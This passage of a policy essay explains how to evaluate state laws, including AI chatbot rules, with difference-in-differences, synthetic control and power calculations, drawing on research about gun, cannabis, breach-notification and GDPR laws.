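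These figures come from the 2021 working paper. In the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Wang and Yang (2025) repeat all three findings but write "most experiments" without giving a percentage, so the direction of the bias is more certain than its exact size.

American states seem to avoid one of these biases. DellaVigna and Kim found no sign that richer or more populous states are more likely to go first. But since 1990, the first states to adopt a law associated with one party have tended to be those whose voters favour that party, so early results may come mostly from places where officials want the law to succeed. If those officials spend more on enforcement than later adopters would, their results will mislead much as those of a Chinese trial do.

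Rivalry can also stop Chinese officials from copying one another when the central government stays out. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) traced 115,679 policies through millions of documents from 2004 to 2020 and found that most began locally. Officials who compete for the same promotions are reluctant to borrow from each other, since a successful copy would add to a rival's record. These rivals often run economically similar places, which have the most to learn from each other. In a later summary, Luo, Wang and Yang (2026) add that adoption of a policy falls by about 40 percent as soon as the official who created it leaves. This drop suggests that governments don't copy policies purely for their results.

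### Experiments on officials

Historical records can't show what an official would have done without the evidence, but a few researchers have tested this directly. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs after seeing the results. They valued studies with large samples more, but didn't distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries. In another, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about evidence that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters than those of mayors who weren't told.

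That is a substantial effect for a single briefing, but reminder letters are cheap, simple and uncontroversial, and they bring in money. *Ideology, Learning, and Policy Diffusion* (Butler, Volden, Dynes and colleagues, 2017) examined more divisive policies. Two surveys described another city's policy on zoning or home foreclosures to American municipal officials and offered them further information. Officials whose ideology inclined them against the policy were less willing to learn more. Their reluctance shrank when the description stressed that the policy had succeeded, or that members of their own party had adopted it elsewhere. The surveys measured interest in learning about a policy, not willingness to vote for it, but they suggest that partisanship affects which results officials look at.

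Officials often fail to use good evidence even when they have no ideological objection to it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 American cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. Most tested small changes to city communications with residents, such as the wording of a letter. The cities later used the tested version in only 27 percent of cases, and the strength of the result did little to predict which ones. The most important factor was whether the trial had altered a message that the city already sent. Cities kept the change in 67 percent of those cases, compared with 12 percent when the trial had required a new message. A regular letter keeps its new wording unless someone changes it back, but someone has to take charge of sending a new letter.

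Learning should have been easy in this case, because the evidence came from the city's own residents, the changes cost little, and nobody had to trust a rival government's account. A legislature considering another state's AI rule has none of these advantages.

### What another government could use

Evaluators can reduce several of these obstacles when they plan a study of an AI rule. For example, if only Democratic states adopt a rule on how chatbots should respond to users who mention suicide, a Republican legislature may never look at the results, however good they are. Recruiting at least one state run by each party at the start would help, even if a trial in two friendly states would be quicker to arrange.

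They should also record what the trial states spent on enforcement and which companies volunteered to help. Otherwise a state with two inspectors may copy a rule that worked in another state because that state had twenty. Neither Brazilian mayors nor Chinese ministries fully accounted for where a result came from, so readers can't be relied on to make this correction themselves. Training might help. Wang and Yang cite an experiment by Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) in which lessons on cause and effect made policymakers more interested in causal evidence and more responsive to it.

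The size of the change also affects whether other governments copy it. A health department that already collects reports on self-harm could add a question about chatbots to its form, and would probably keep asking it after the study. If the study depends on a new reporting office, another state would have to create and fund one before it could use the findings. Because laws now spread quickly, a rough estimate of costs and harms available before other legislatures vote may have more influence than a precise one three years later, but only if the rough estimate is accurate enough to detect an effect.

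## What statistical comparisons of state laws can detect

Researchers have spent decades comparing states with and without particular laws on guns, drugs, health care and, more recently, data breaches. There is far more data on these laws than on AI rules so far. The comparisons give a good idea of how large a law's effect must be, and how common the harm must be, for this method to detect the effect.

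### Difference-in-differences

Suppose that several states adopt a rule for chatbots. In those states, the harms it targets fall from 40 to 30 per 100,000 residents. In the other states they fall from 42 to 37. The subtraction described earlier for California and Arizona then gives:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

effect = (30 − 40) − (37 − 42) = −10 − (−5) = −5

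The rule prevented an estimated 5 harms per 100,000 residents. Comparing only the adopting states before and after the rule would have given an estimate of 10, which includes an improvement that happened everywhere. Comparing the two groups only after adoption would have given 7, which includes a gap of 2 that already existed.

The calculation relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which here means that without the rule, harms in the adopting states would also have fallen by 5, from 40 to 35. Researchers often check whether harms in the two groups of states moved together before the rule. But Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model* that this doesn't test the assumption, because nobody can observe what would have happened afterwards without the rule. Harms in two groups of states can follow the same trend for a decade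 and then diverge for reasons unrelated to the rule.

The assumption also depends on how researchers measure change. Suppose that harms in the other states had fallen from 84 to 74. Harms in the adopting states also fell by 10, from 40 to 30, so a researcher comparing absolute changes would estimate that the rule had no effect. A researcher working in percentages would credit the rule with preventing about 5 harms, because the other states' 12 percent drop would have left the adopting states at about 35. The choice of measure matters less when the two groups start at similar levels.

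The method also assumes that the rule has no effect in other states and no effect before it starts. If a company responded to the rule by making its chatbot safer everywhere, the estimate would be too small. If companies change their products when the governor signs the bill, a year before the rule starts, the "before" figures already include part of the effect.

### Why states pass laws when they do

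Legislatures don't adopt laws at random. *Choosing an analytic approach* (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, 2025) notes that states with high overdose rates may be more likely to pass laws meant to reduce overdoses. If harm is also rising faster in those states, a useful law can look harmful. For example, harm might be rising by 4 a year in the states that adopt a rule and by 1 a year elsewhere. If the rule cuts the increase in the adopting states by 2, harm there still rises by 2 a year, which is 1 more than elsewhere, so a difference-in-differences estimate would wrongly show that the rule increased harm.

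The error can go the other way if a legislature reacts to one unusually bad year. For example, harm jumps from 40 to 50 by chance, the legislature acts, and harm returns to 40, as it would have anyway. The law then gets credit for a drop of 10. AI laws seem prone to both errors because legislators often act after a widely reported case. The same publicity may lead doctors and police to ask about chatbots more often, which raises the recorded number of incidents even if the true number stays the same.

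States also tend to pass several related laws within a few years. Colorado introduced medical cannabis in 2010, legal protection for people who report an overdose in 2012, wider access to the overdose antidote naloxone in 2013, and recreational cannabis in 2014. Simply comparing Colorado with other states before and after 2014 would mix up the effects of all four laws. *Recreational and Medical Cannabis Legalization and Opioid Prescriptions and Mortality* (Nguyen, McGinty and colleagues, 2024) instead compared Colorado only with states, such as Washington, that already had the first three laws but not yet the fourth. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer states to compare.

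### When states adopt a law at different dates

Stone and colleagues describe staggered adoption, in which states pass similar laws in different years, as the most common situation in state policy research. Researchers long analyzed it with a regression called two-way fixed effects, which estimates a separate baseline for each state and a shift common to all states for each year. Econometricians have since shown that this method can misestimate a law's effect because it uses some states that already have the law as comparisons for states that adopt it later.

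Suppose a rule lowers harm by 1 in its first year and by a further 3 in its second, as companies learn to comply. Ohio adopts it in 2027 and Michigan in 2028. During 2028, harm falls by 1 in Michigan and by 3 in Ohio. With Ohio as the comparison, the rule's estimated effect in Michigan is −1 − (−3) = +2, so it appears to have increased harm although it reduced harm in both states. Newer methods avoid this error by comparing Michigan only with states that don't yet have the rule.

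This discovery cast doubt on many published studies. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to replicate 1,430 estimates from 116 economics papers and recalculated most of them with newer methods. The sign changed in 12 to 15 percent of the comparisons. Many of these reversals could have been noise, because the old and new estimates had different signs and also differed by a statistically significant amount in only 3 to 4 percent of the comparisons. The newer methods were less precise, with standard errors 9 percent larger on average for one method and 40 percent larger for the other.

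Using the older regression therefore doesn't make a study worthless. But neither it nor the newer methods help if the parallel-trends assumption is wrong, and Hull's analysis doesn't measure how often that happens. Hull also found fewer reversals with one of the newer methods in studies where more places never adopted the policy. Few such places remain when a law spreads fast. By 2017, for example, 44 of the 50 states had adopted standing orders that let pharmacies supply naloxone without an individual prescription. Stone and colleagues used four suitable methods to estimate the effect of these orders on overdose deaths. The estimates differed in sign, and none was statistically significant.

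### Building a comparison state

If only one state adopts a rule, researchers can use synthetic control, which compares that state with a weighted mix of other states chosen to match its earlier record. For example, if the adopting state had 40 harms per 100,000 residents, a mix weighted 60 percent to a state with 50 and 40 percent to a state with 25 would match it. In practice, the mix has to match many years of data, and often income and population as well. After the law takes effect, the gap between the state and the mix is the estimate of the law's impact.

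A mix of other states that has tracked the adopting state through several rises and falls is a more convincing comparison than an average that only had a similar slope. To judge whether a gap that opens after the law passes could be chance, researchers pretend that each comparison state passed the law and calculate its gap too. If the real adopter has the largest gap among 20 states, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 20, or 5 percent. With fewer than 19 comparison states, even the largest gap can't meet the usual 5 percent standard.

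Some states have no good match. If a state has the highest rate of harm in the country, any average of other states will be lower. California may be such a state, given its concentration of AI companies and early users. Stone and colleagues describe an extended version of the method that uses a statistical model to correct for a poor match, but the result then depends partly on the model.

### Fifty states are a small sample

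Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for at least 80 percent. To find out how much power studies of state laws have, Griffin and colleagues started with the actual opioid death rates of the 50 states from 1999 to 2016. They gave each of some randomly chosen states an imaginary law with a random start date and changed its later death rates by a known amount. They then checked how often common statistical methods detected the effect, using 5,000 versions of the data for each setup.

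When the imaginary law changed deaths by 5 percent, or about 700 deaths nationally, the linear models detected the change only 4 to 11 percent of the time. Standard difference-in-differences detected a 25 percent change in 30 states at most 40 percent of the time. An autoregressive model, which predicts each year's deaths partly from the previous year's, detected it 81 percent of the time.

Many of the methods also found effects that did not exist. When the imaginary law did nothing, a test at the 5 percent level should have reported an effect 5 percent of the time, but some versions of standard difference-in-differences reported one up to 67 percent of the time. Fifty states over 18 years supply 900 data points, but a state's death rate is usually close to its rate the year before, so the data contain much less information than 900 independent observations would. Adjusting for this reduced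 the false positive rate to between 9 and 17 percent when at least five states had the law.

These simulations were also kinder than real life. The computer chose the adopting states at random, so they didn't differ systematically from the rest.

Low power makes positive findings less trustworthy as well as rarer. If 100 of 200 laws reduce harm and the other 100 do nothing, tests with 10 percent power and a 5 percent false-alarm rate would find significant effects for 10 of the useful laws and 5 of the useless ones, so a third of the discoveries would be false. For the 10 useful laws, the estimated effects would tend to be too large, because a small effect reaches significance only when chance has made it look bigger. A finding of "no significant effect" would be little evidence that a law doesn't work, since 90 of the 100 useful laws would get the same result.

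### Medical cannabis and opioid deaths

Research on medical cannabis shows how a finding can reverse as data accumulate. Legalization could plausibly save lives if patients in pain used cannabis instead of opioids. According to Psychiatric News, a 2014 study of the years 1999 to 2010 found that opioid overdose deaths fell by 24.8 percent after states introduced medical cannabis laws. Shover, Davis and colleagues later repeated the analysis with similar methods in *Association between medical cannabis laws and opioid overdose mortality has reversed*. They found that the laws were associated with 21 percent fewer deaths in the original period, but 23 percent more when they extended the data to 2017.

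The early result came from only 13 states, mostly in the West, where the opioid epidemic was slower, according to Route Fifty's *The Misplaced Optimism in Legal Pot* (2019). This made the effect of the law hard to separate from the effect of the region. The result also depended on the final year studied. Shover's team, quoted in the Washington Free Beacon, explains that a study ending in any year from 2008 to 2012 would have agreed with the original, while one ending in 2013 would have been inconclusive. Shover told Psychiatric News that the later figure doesn't mean the laws increased deaths. If a method gives opposite answers over two periods, it is probably measuring something other than the law's effect in at least one of them.

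Nguyen and colleagues applied a newer method for staggered adoption to data from 2006 to 2020 and found no clear effect of medical or recreational cannabis laws on total opioid deaths. Their estimate for recreational laws, based on seven states, was 3 fewer deaths per 100,000 people. But the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 8 fewer to 2 more, and the national average was 10.5, so the data were compatible with anything from a 78 percent fall to a 20 percent rise. The older method would have misled them on this question, because it gave a large and statistically significant reduction.

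### The right to carry guns

Right-to-carry laws require officials to give a concealed-handgun permit to nearly anyone who applies. In 1997 the economists John Lott and David Mustard reported that these laws reduced crime, and other researchers soon disagreed. A National Research Council panel reviewed the evidence in 2004. According to *The Impact of Right to Carry Laws and the NRC Report* (2014), 15 of the panel's 16 academic members essentially concluded that the research couldn't show whether the laws increased or decreased crime.

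More studies didn't settle the effect on murder. In *Justify your model*, Schell, Morral and colleagues list seven estimates published between 2005 and 2014, ranging from a 5 percent decrease in murders to a 7 percent increase. The studies used similar or identical data, so the disagreement came largely from the researchers' statistical choices. Two of the estimates come from one 2008 paper, which found a statistically significant 6 percent increase when it treated the differences between states as fixed and a 1 percent increase that chance could explain when it treated them as random.

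In *How Do Right-To-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper asked what the data would show under weaker assumptions. They limited how far states could diverge instead of requiring them to follow exactly parallel trends. Under some of these limits, the data don't even show whether the laws raise or lower crime, so those results are not much use to a legislator who has to vote.

The evidence became clearer as more states adopted right-to-carry laws and more years passed. Donohue, Aneja and Weber (2017) used synthetic control and found that violent crime was 13 to 15 percent higher ten years after adoption than it would otherwise have been. *Estimating the effect of U.S. concealed carry laws on homicide* (Bondy, Cai and Donohue, 2023) reports that the research organization RAND had by then given its highest evidence rating to the conclusion that the laws increase homicides. Murder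 remains harder to study than violent crime as a whole, partly because it is much rarer. The review *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* notes that the synthetic-control study found no significant effect on homicide.

Bondy and colleagues also checked a 2022 paper by Carlisle Moody and Lott, which found that right-to-carry laws, and newer laws that drop the permit requirement, reduce homicide. The paper's model failed their check for parallel trends, and its results depended on a few outliers from states with small populations. They point out that Lott's early findings encouraged states to adopt right-to-carry laws decades before there was enough data for a consensus. Legislators who want to copy an AI law after its first year or two will also be acting before there is enough data.

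### How many incidents a study needs

The opioid simulations concern a harm that kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. Many AI harms are much rarer, and a simple calculation shows how that affects statistical power. Suppose two groups of states have equal populations, and only one group adopts a new rule. Let N be the number of incidents expected in each group over the study period without the rule. If the rule prevents a quarter of them, the group that adopts it expects 0.75N incidents, a difference of 0.25N.

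The actual counts will vary by chance. If the incidents are rare and independent, the variance of each count equals its expected value. The difference between the counts then has a variance of N + 0.75N, or 1.75N, and a standard deviation of √(1.75N).

At the 5 percent significance level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard deviations from zero. For that to happen 80 percent of the time, the expected difference must be larger by another 0.84 standard deviations, which makes 2.80 in total. So:

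0.25N = 2.80 × √(1.75N)

N = 2.80² × 1.75 ÷ 0.25² ≈ 220

Each group needs about 220 expected incidents under the old rate. The rule would bring the adopting group down to about 165. Smaller effects require far more incidents:

| Share of incidents that the rule prevents | Expected incidents needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 50% | 47 |
| 25% | 220 |
| 10% | 1,490 |
| 5% | 6,120 |

The AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents of all kinds worldwide for 2025. Even if all of them had happened in the United States, split evenly between the two groups of states, 181 per group would be too few for the comparison. Researchers could add more years, but AI products change so much each year that later incidents might have different causes.

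The figure of 220 is also a minimum. It assumes that the two groups would have had identical rates without the rule. If researchers have to estimate each group's earlier rate from an equally long period before the rule, as difference-in-differences does, each group needs about 470 expected incidents in each period. If the adopting states have a tenth of the population, the country needs about 1,080 expected incidents in total, instead of the 440 needed with equal groups. AI incidents are also often not independent, because one faulty update can harm many users at once, and researchers learn little more from a hundred incidents with a single cause than from one.

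### What this means for catastrophic risks

Suppose AI causes a catastrophe somewhere in the country once a decade on average, and half the population lives in states with a rule that prevents a quarter of the catastrophes there. Without the rule, each half of the country would average one every 20 years. At that rate, a study would need 4,400 years to reach 220 expected catastrophes in each group. Even if the rule prevented every catastrophe, the states without it would need to have at least six for the difference to meet the 5 percent standard, and the study would need about 160 years to have 80 percent power.

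At that rate, half of the country would have about a 61 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe even with no rule. A safe decade is therefore at most slight evidence that a strict law prevented catastrophes, or that a lenient state did not need such a law.

The rules may still be useful, but legislators will have to judge them on other evidence. Researchers who study mass shootings face a milder version of this problem. The RAND economist Rosanna Smart told Governing that mass shootings are rare enough to limit what researchers can learn from the data. She said it may still be worth adopting policies with stronger evidence against more common forms of violence, since they may reduce mass shootings too.

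Regulators could do something similar with AI by studying more common events that might lead to catastrophes, such as thefts of model weights or successful attempts to get dangerous instructions from a model. They would then need a separate argument that fewer of these events means fewer catastrophes. The link is fairly direct for mass shootings, because a law that keeps guns from violent people can prevent both large and small attacks. It is often weaker for AI. For example, a rule that halves chatbot fraud might do nothing to stop someone from using AI to design a pathogen.

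### Where comparisons of states have worked

State comparisons may still be useful for more common harms. Because of the disputes over gun laws, researchers at RAND tested their methods before using them. Like Griffin and colleagues, they added imaginary laws to real data, in this case on firearm deaths, and found that almost all the usual models produced too many false positives. They then applied the best-performing model to real laws.

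*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (Schell, Smart and colleagues, 2024) reports results for ten types of gun policy, using deaths in all 50 states over four decades. The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their data sources, model and main comparisons in advance. This prevents researchers from trying many models and reporting the one they like, which is a serious risk when reasonable choices can change an estimate from a decrease in murders to an increase.

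Their clearest result for a single type of law is for child-access prevention laws, which require gun owners to store firearms where children can't get them. Five years after adoption, these laws had reduced total firearm deaths by an estimated 6 percent, with a 98 percent probability that the true effect was a reduction. That probability depends on the model and on the team's starting assumption that a single law was unlikely to change deaths by more than about 20 percent. But other research supports the finding. In a 2020 review, RAND had already given its highest evidence rating to the claim that these laws reduce firearm injuries and deaths among children, according to RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023).

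For most of the other policies, the team couldn't be confident whether deaths rose or fell, but the combined effect was much clearer. States with the most restrictive set of policies could expect 20 percent fewer firearm deaths than states with the most permissive set, with a 99 percent probability of some reduction. Evaluators of AI rules might likewise find it easier to detect the effect of a package of chatbot rules than the effect of each rule separately. But another state would then know that the package works without knowing which parts it could leave out.

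Effects are also easier to detect when the outcome is frequent. Parker's *Guns in Public*, published in July 2026, examines eleven states that stopped requiring permits to carry a concealed gun between 2015 and 2019. It uses monthly crime records from thousands of police agencies instead of annual state totals. In the year after the change, violent crime rose by about 7 percent and assaults with firearms rose by about 12 percent. Property crimes and assaults with other weapons didn't change significantly. A general crime wave is therefore an unlikely explanation, since it would probably have raised those figures too.

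Gun assaults began to rise after the laws passed but before they took effect, so a study that measured change from the date they took effect would have included some of the effect in its baseline. Police also recorded about 14 percent fewer weapons-law violations and made more than 20 percent fewer arrests for them, partly because carrying without a permit was no longer illegal. Anyone who judged the laws by the number of recorded violations would have thought public safety had improved.

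Some AI rules could support studies like Parker's. If a state restricted chatbots for people under 18, and hospitals recorded patients' ages and the dates of self-harm, researchers could compare self-harm among 17-year-olds and 19-year-olds in that state, then check whether the same gap emerged in states without the rule. A local recession or a change in how the state's hospitals record self-harm would affect both ages and largely cancel out. But detailed records don't increase the number of states that can be compared. If only three states had the rule, and all three also restricted teenagers' use of social media that year, researchers might not be able to separate the two effects even with millions of hospital records.

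## Privacy laws compared across states and countries

Privacy law offers the longest-running comparison of rules for digital companies. California's law on data breaches took effect in 2003, and by 2018 all fifty states had one. The European Union has enforced its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) since 2018, and more than twenty American states have passed broad privacy laws. Researchers have had up to two decades to study these laws, but they still disagree about what some of the oldest ones changed.

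### Breach notification laws

A breach notification law requires an organization that loses people's personal data to tell them. This could reduce identity theft because people who are notified can freeze their credit or close an account, and because companies may protect their data better to avoid having to notify anyone. The customer's home state determines which law applies, so an Oregon retailer that loses Californians' data must notify them as California requires.

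Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti's *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2008) was the first known attempt to measure these laws' effect on identity theft. It used identity-theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2002 to 2006, by which time 28 states had adopted a law, and found no statistically significant change. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Please read more carefully* (2008) rightly rejected a trade publication's conclusion that the laws "Don't Reduce ID Theft", since a study can easily miss a small effect.

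The estimated effect of breach notification laws on identity theft grew when more data became available. *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, by Schneier, reports that the researchers found a reduction of about 2 percent using figures up to 2007. With two more years of data, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) reported that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent. In *Evaluating Data Breach Disclosure Laws* (2011), Romanosky explained that the longer period supplied more observations and gave companies and consumers more time to adapt.

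The extra observations are the more convincing explanation, because the researchers found no general sign that the laws grew stronger over time. In a draft that also uses data up to 2009, Romanosky and colleagues estimate a reduction of 5.7 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 1.7 to 9.8 percent). The earlier estimate of 2 percent falls inside that interval, so the results conflict less than the headlines suggested. The later result is also somewhat fragile, because the reduction was about 4 percent and only marginally significant when the researchers measured complaints per 100,000 residents instead of percentage changes.

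The draft measures all reported identity theft, including theft that starts with a lost wallet or stolen mail, so the 6 percent also appears to be a share of that total. In a survey it cites, 35 percent of identity fraud involved information that businesses controlled. If the laws affected only that part, they would have had to prevent about 16 percent of it to reduce the total by 5.7 percent. The letters alone seem unlikely to have done that, since another survey found that 44 percent of identity-theft victims ignored them. Either companies improved their security considerably or the estimate is too high.

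Companies report many breaches only because the law requires it, so the recorded number can rise while the true number falls. In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states adopted these laws. Better reporting could have hidden an improvement, but they also found no long-term decrease in the misuse of stolen data, which is harder to attribute to better reporting.

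A more recent paper, *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024), tests whether customers punish companies that lose their data, which is supposed to be a main reason for companies to improve their security. It studies Home Depot, an American home improvement chain from which criminals stole 56 million card numbers in 2014. The paper compares 188 stores within three miles of a Lowe's, Home Depot's main rival, with 114 stores that were farther from one. Angry customers could easily switch only in the first group, but sales there did not fall relative to the second. The paper concludes that disclosure laws may be ineffective.

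That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The estimated effect on sales was almost exactly zero, but the margin of error ran from a fall of about 16 percent to a rise of about 19 percent. The estimate for store visits was more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5 percent unlikely. But this breach was first revealed by a journalist rather than by a legally required notice. Even if no customers changed shops, the laws could still work by prompting people to protect their accounts or by exposing companies to lawsuits and regulators.

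### Comparing provisions instead of whole laws

The main estimates in these studies of state laws treat a breach law as something a state either has or lacks. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, recorded when each state adopted each provision and used a form of synthetic control for staggered adoption. The outcome was again identity-theft reports to the FTC, this time up to 2020.

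| Provision | Estimated change in reported identity theft |
|---|---|
| Notify the people affected (the basic law) | −5.6% |
| Notify a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notify credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Notify people within a fixed time | −9.3% |
| Cover encrypted data if the key is stolen too | −11.5% |
| Let consumers sue | −3.4% |
| Notify people even if the company judges the risk to be low | +4.9% |

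The last figure is surprising. An earlier draft, quoted in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, put it at 4 percent. Kesari suggests that companies must investigate a breach before claiming an exemption for low-risk cases, and that companies able to investigate tend to have better security. The chance of avoiding an embarrassing letter may also encourage companies to invest in security in advance. Alternatively, the additional letters may simply have led more people to report identity theft, although Kesari finds little evidence for this.

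These estimates may explain why Romanosky and colleagues found that strict laws did no better than lenient ones. They called a law strict if it had a low threshold for notification, covered all kinds of organizations and let consumers sue. Kesari found more reported identity theft under laws with a low threshold and less under laws that let consumers sue. A law with both features could therefore look no better than a law with neither, and a researcher who compared only overall strictness would wrongly conclude that the details don't matter.

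Studying individual provisions also lets researchers make comparisons once all fifty states have a breach law. No state is left without a law to compare against, but researchers can still compare states that require notice to a regulator with states that don't. Legislators can also act on the findings more easily. Kesari argues that a federal law repeating the basic duty would add little, since every state already imposes it, whereas a state without regulator notification could add it by amending one section.

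The figures in the table are less certain than they look. Kesari's summary of them gives no margins of error. The model adjusts for differences in population and internet access but not for the other provisions in a state's breach law. If a state introduced regulator notification and a time limit in the same amendment, the estimate for each may include some of the other's effect, so legislators shouldn't add the percentages together.

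Kesari reports that Sullivan and Maniff, who used a simpler regression and data up to 2015, also linked less identity theft to notifying regulators, notifying credit agencies and letting consumers sue. Their results for encryption, time limits and the low-risk exemption were the opposite of Kesari's. A legislator choosing one provision to copy should therefore prefer regulator notification, on which the two studies agree, to the encryption rule, even though the encryption rule has the largest estimated effect in the table.

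### Europe's data protection law

The GDPR gives people in the EU rights over data about them, such as the right to see or delete it, and limits what organizations may do with it. The maximum fine is 20 million euros or 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews research from the law's first five years, most of which found harm to companies. Jia and colleagues estimated that the number of venture capital deals for EU technology companies fell by 26 percent after enforcement began. Koski and Valmari found that profit margins fell by 1.9 percent in data-intensive industries, but found no clear effect across all companies.

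Many of the studies in Johnson's review found that smaller companies suffered more. Competition also weakened among the vendors that supply websites with advertising and visitor statistics. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) found that websites used fewer of these vendors after the law took effect. Google lost business too, but less than its rivals, so its market share rose.

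There is also evidence that the law reduced the use of data, as lawmakers intended. Demirer and colleagues examined companies that used Microsoft's cloud service. Johnson reports that in the GDPR's second year, the EU companies stored 26 percent less data and did 15 percent less computing than if they had followed the American trend.

Johnson names three problems that affect much of this research. The first is the lack of a clean comparison group. The GDPR took effect across the EU on the same day, so researchers can't compare early adopters with late ones, and anything else that affected the European economy after May 2018 could look like an effect of the law. Companies elsewhere are an imperfect comparison group because many serve Europeans and must also comply. If investors responded by moving money from Europe to the United States, a comparison between the two would count the move twice,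 as a loss in Europe and a gain in America.

To see how far the GDPR's influence spread, Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before it took effect to six months after. The law covers websites based in the EU and websites based elsewhere that target people in the EU. It doesn't cover an American website's dealings with American visitors, yet websites reduced their use of outside vendors even in those cases. Companies may have found it simpler to treat all visitors alike, or may have been unsure whether the law applied to them.

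Researchers could still use non-EU websites with mainly non-EU audiences as a comparison. Johnson notes that the reduction was very small at those sites.

The second problem is uneven compliance. In a survey, most companies said they weren't fully compliant with the GDPR when enforcement began. Regulators complained that websites were loading trackers before asking for consent, but didn't fine anyone in that industry until the end of 2020. Several studies found that websites cut their use of vendors or tracking cookies in May 2018 but returned to the old level within months. Regulators can learn little from this about what the GDPR would do if websites obeyed it. A state that passes a chatbot law but hires nobody to enforce it could get a similar result.

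Some researchers have used differences in enforcement between EU countries to study the GDPR's effects. A 2008 survey asked businesses in each EU country how strict their data regulator was. German and Swedish regulators had the strictest reputations, and Bulgarian and Greek ones the most lenient. Several studies found that the GDPR had larger effects in countries with stricter regulators, even after allowing for differences in income. Since the text of the law is the same everywhere in the EU, this suggests that companies respond to the enforcement they expect.

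Third, the GDPR changes the data that researchers use to study it. If a website can count only visitors who accept tracking, and 120 of its 1,000 daily visitors refuse, its recorded number of visitors falls by 12 percent although nobody has stayed away. Goldberg and colleagues studied data from Adobe, whose software many websites use to count visits and sales, and found that recorded activity by European users fell by about 12 percent after the GDPR. They calculated how much of the drop could have come from missing consent and concluded that real page views and online sales fell by at least about 0.5 percent. AI rules can cause the same problem. A state that forbids companies to keep children's conversations with chatbots protects the children's privacy but makes it harder to check whether the conversations have become safer.

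### State privacy laws and people's willingness to share data

The newer American laws resemble parts of the GDPR and took effect on different dates in different states. *In Privacy We Trust* (Demirci, Israeli and Ascarza, 2025) studied an app that rewards people for uploading their shopping receipts and sells what it learns from them. In January 2023, new laws in California and Virginia gave residents more control over their data, including the right to opt out of its sale. Uploads in those two states rose by 9.2 percent compared with a weighted mix of other states, and the increase was largest among users who had shared least before. The researchers conclude that privacy protection made people more willing to share.

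They found a similar pattern in a federal survey of household spending, which the two laws don't cover. Respondents in California and Virginia answered more of the questions and raised fewer privacy concerns than before. But two states are a small sample, and there was no such change in the survey after California's first privacy law took effect in 2020. The app also introduced new privacy controls around the time of the 2023 laws. Users may have responded to those controls rather than to their legal rights, in which case there could be no increase on another app that complies with the same laws.

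It's also hard to say whether more uploads are good for the people who make them. Demirci and colleagues' figures imply that the app could have gotten the same result by raising its rewards by about two points, or a fifth of a cent, per offer. If this measures the value of the laws to users, it is tiny. If people overestimate how well the laws protect them, they may now be sharing more than they would want to.

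*Privacy Regulation and Fintech Lending*, a study of mortgages by Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, uses a stronger comparison. It examines California's 2020 law by comparing counties on either side of the state's border. Within those counties, it also compares banks with financial technology companies (fintechs), because the law should do more to reassure people about sharing data with a fintech than with a bank. The law increased applications to fintechs much more than applications to banks, and fintechs' market share rose by 19 percent.

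According to Sanchez del Villar's 2023 slides on the study, the data run from 2018 to 2021 and the neighbouring counties are in Arizona, Nevada and Oregon. Comparing neighbouring counties largely cancels out the effect of a local housing boom, but an event that favoured fintechs only on the Californian side would still distort the comparison. The pandemic could have done this if more bank branches closed in California than across the border.

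As with medical cannabis laws, a privacy rule's apparent effect on mortgages can depend on when the study ends. In the early 2000s, some counties in the San Francisco Bay Area required financial companies to get customers' permission before sharing their information. *Screening incentives and privacy protection in financial markets* (Kim and Wagman, 2015) compared five counties in the area. From 2001 to 2006, lenders rejected fewer mortgage applications where such a rule applied, which looks like a benefit to borrowers. But during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, foreclosures began at a higher rate there.

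Kim and Wagman argue that lenders have more reason to investigate applicants thoroughly when they can sell the information they gather. When the permission rule made that information less valuable, lenders checked less carefully and approved more people who couldn't repay. Because there were only five counties, differences in their housing markets could explain some of the gap in foreclosures, but both results fit the predictions of Kim and Wagman's model.

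### Why costs are easier to measure than benefits

Johnson concedes that research on the GDPR has documented its unintended consequences but "perhaps neglected the intended consequences". One reason is that the costs to companies show up in revenue, profits and investment, which accounts and commercial databases already record, often from years before the law. But the benefits of privacy are spread over millions of people and often consist of harms that didn't happen, such as fraud.

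Researchers can ask people what privacy is worth to them, but the answers are hard to use. Johnson reports that Sobolewski and Paliński surveyed Polish university students and estimated that four of the GDPR's rights were worth 6.50 euros a month per person. Over the whole EU, that would come to almost 40 billion euros a year. A professional association had estimated that the world's 500 largest companies would spend 7.8 billion dollars on compliance. The EU-wide figure depends on hypothetical choices by a group of students in one country, so comparing the two estimates doesn't establish that the benefits far exceed the costs. Another survey found that Norwegian students felt no more in control of their data after 2018 than before. Decarolis and Firullo argue that people have gained only part of the intended benefit from their new rights, partly because constant requests for consent wear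 them out.

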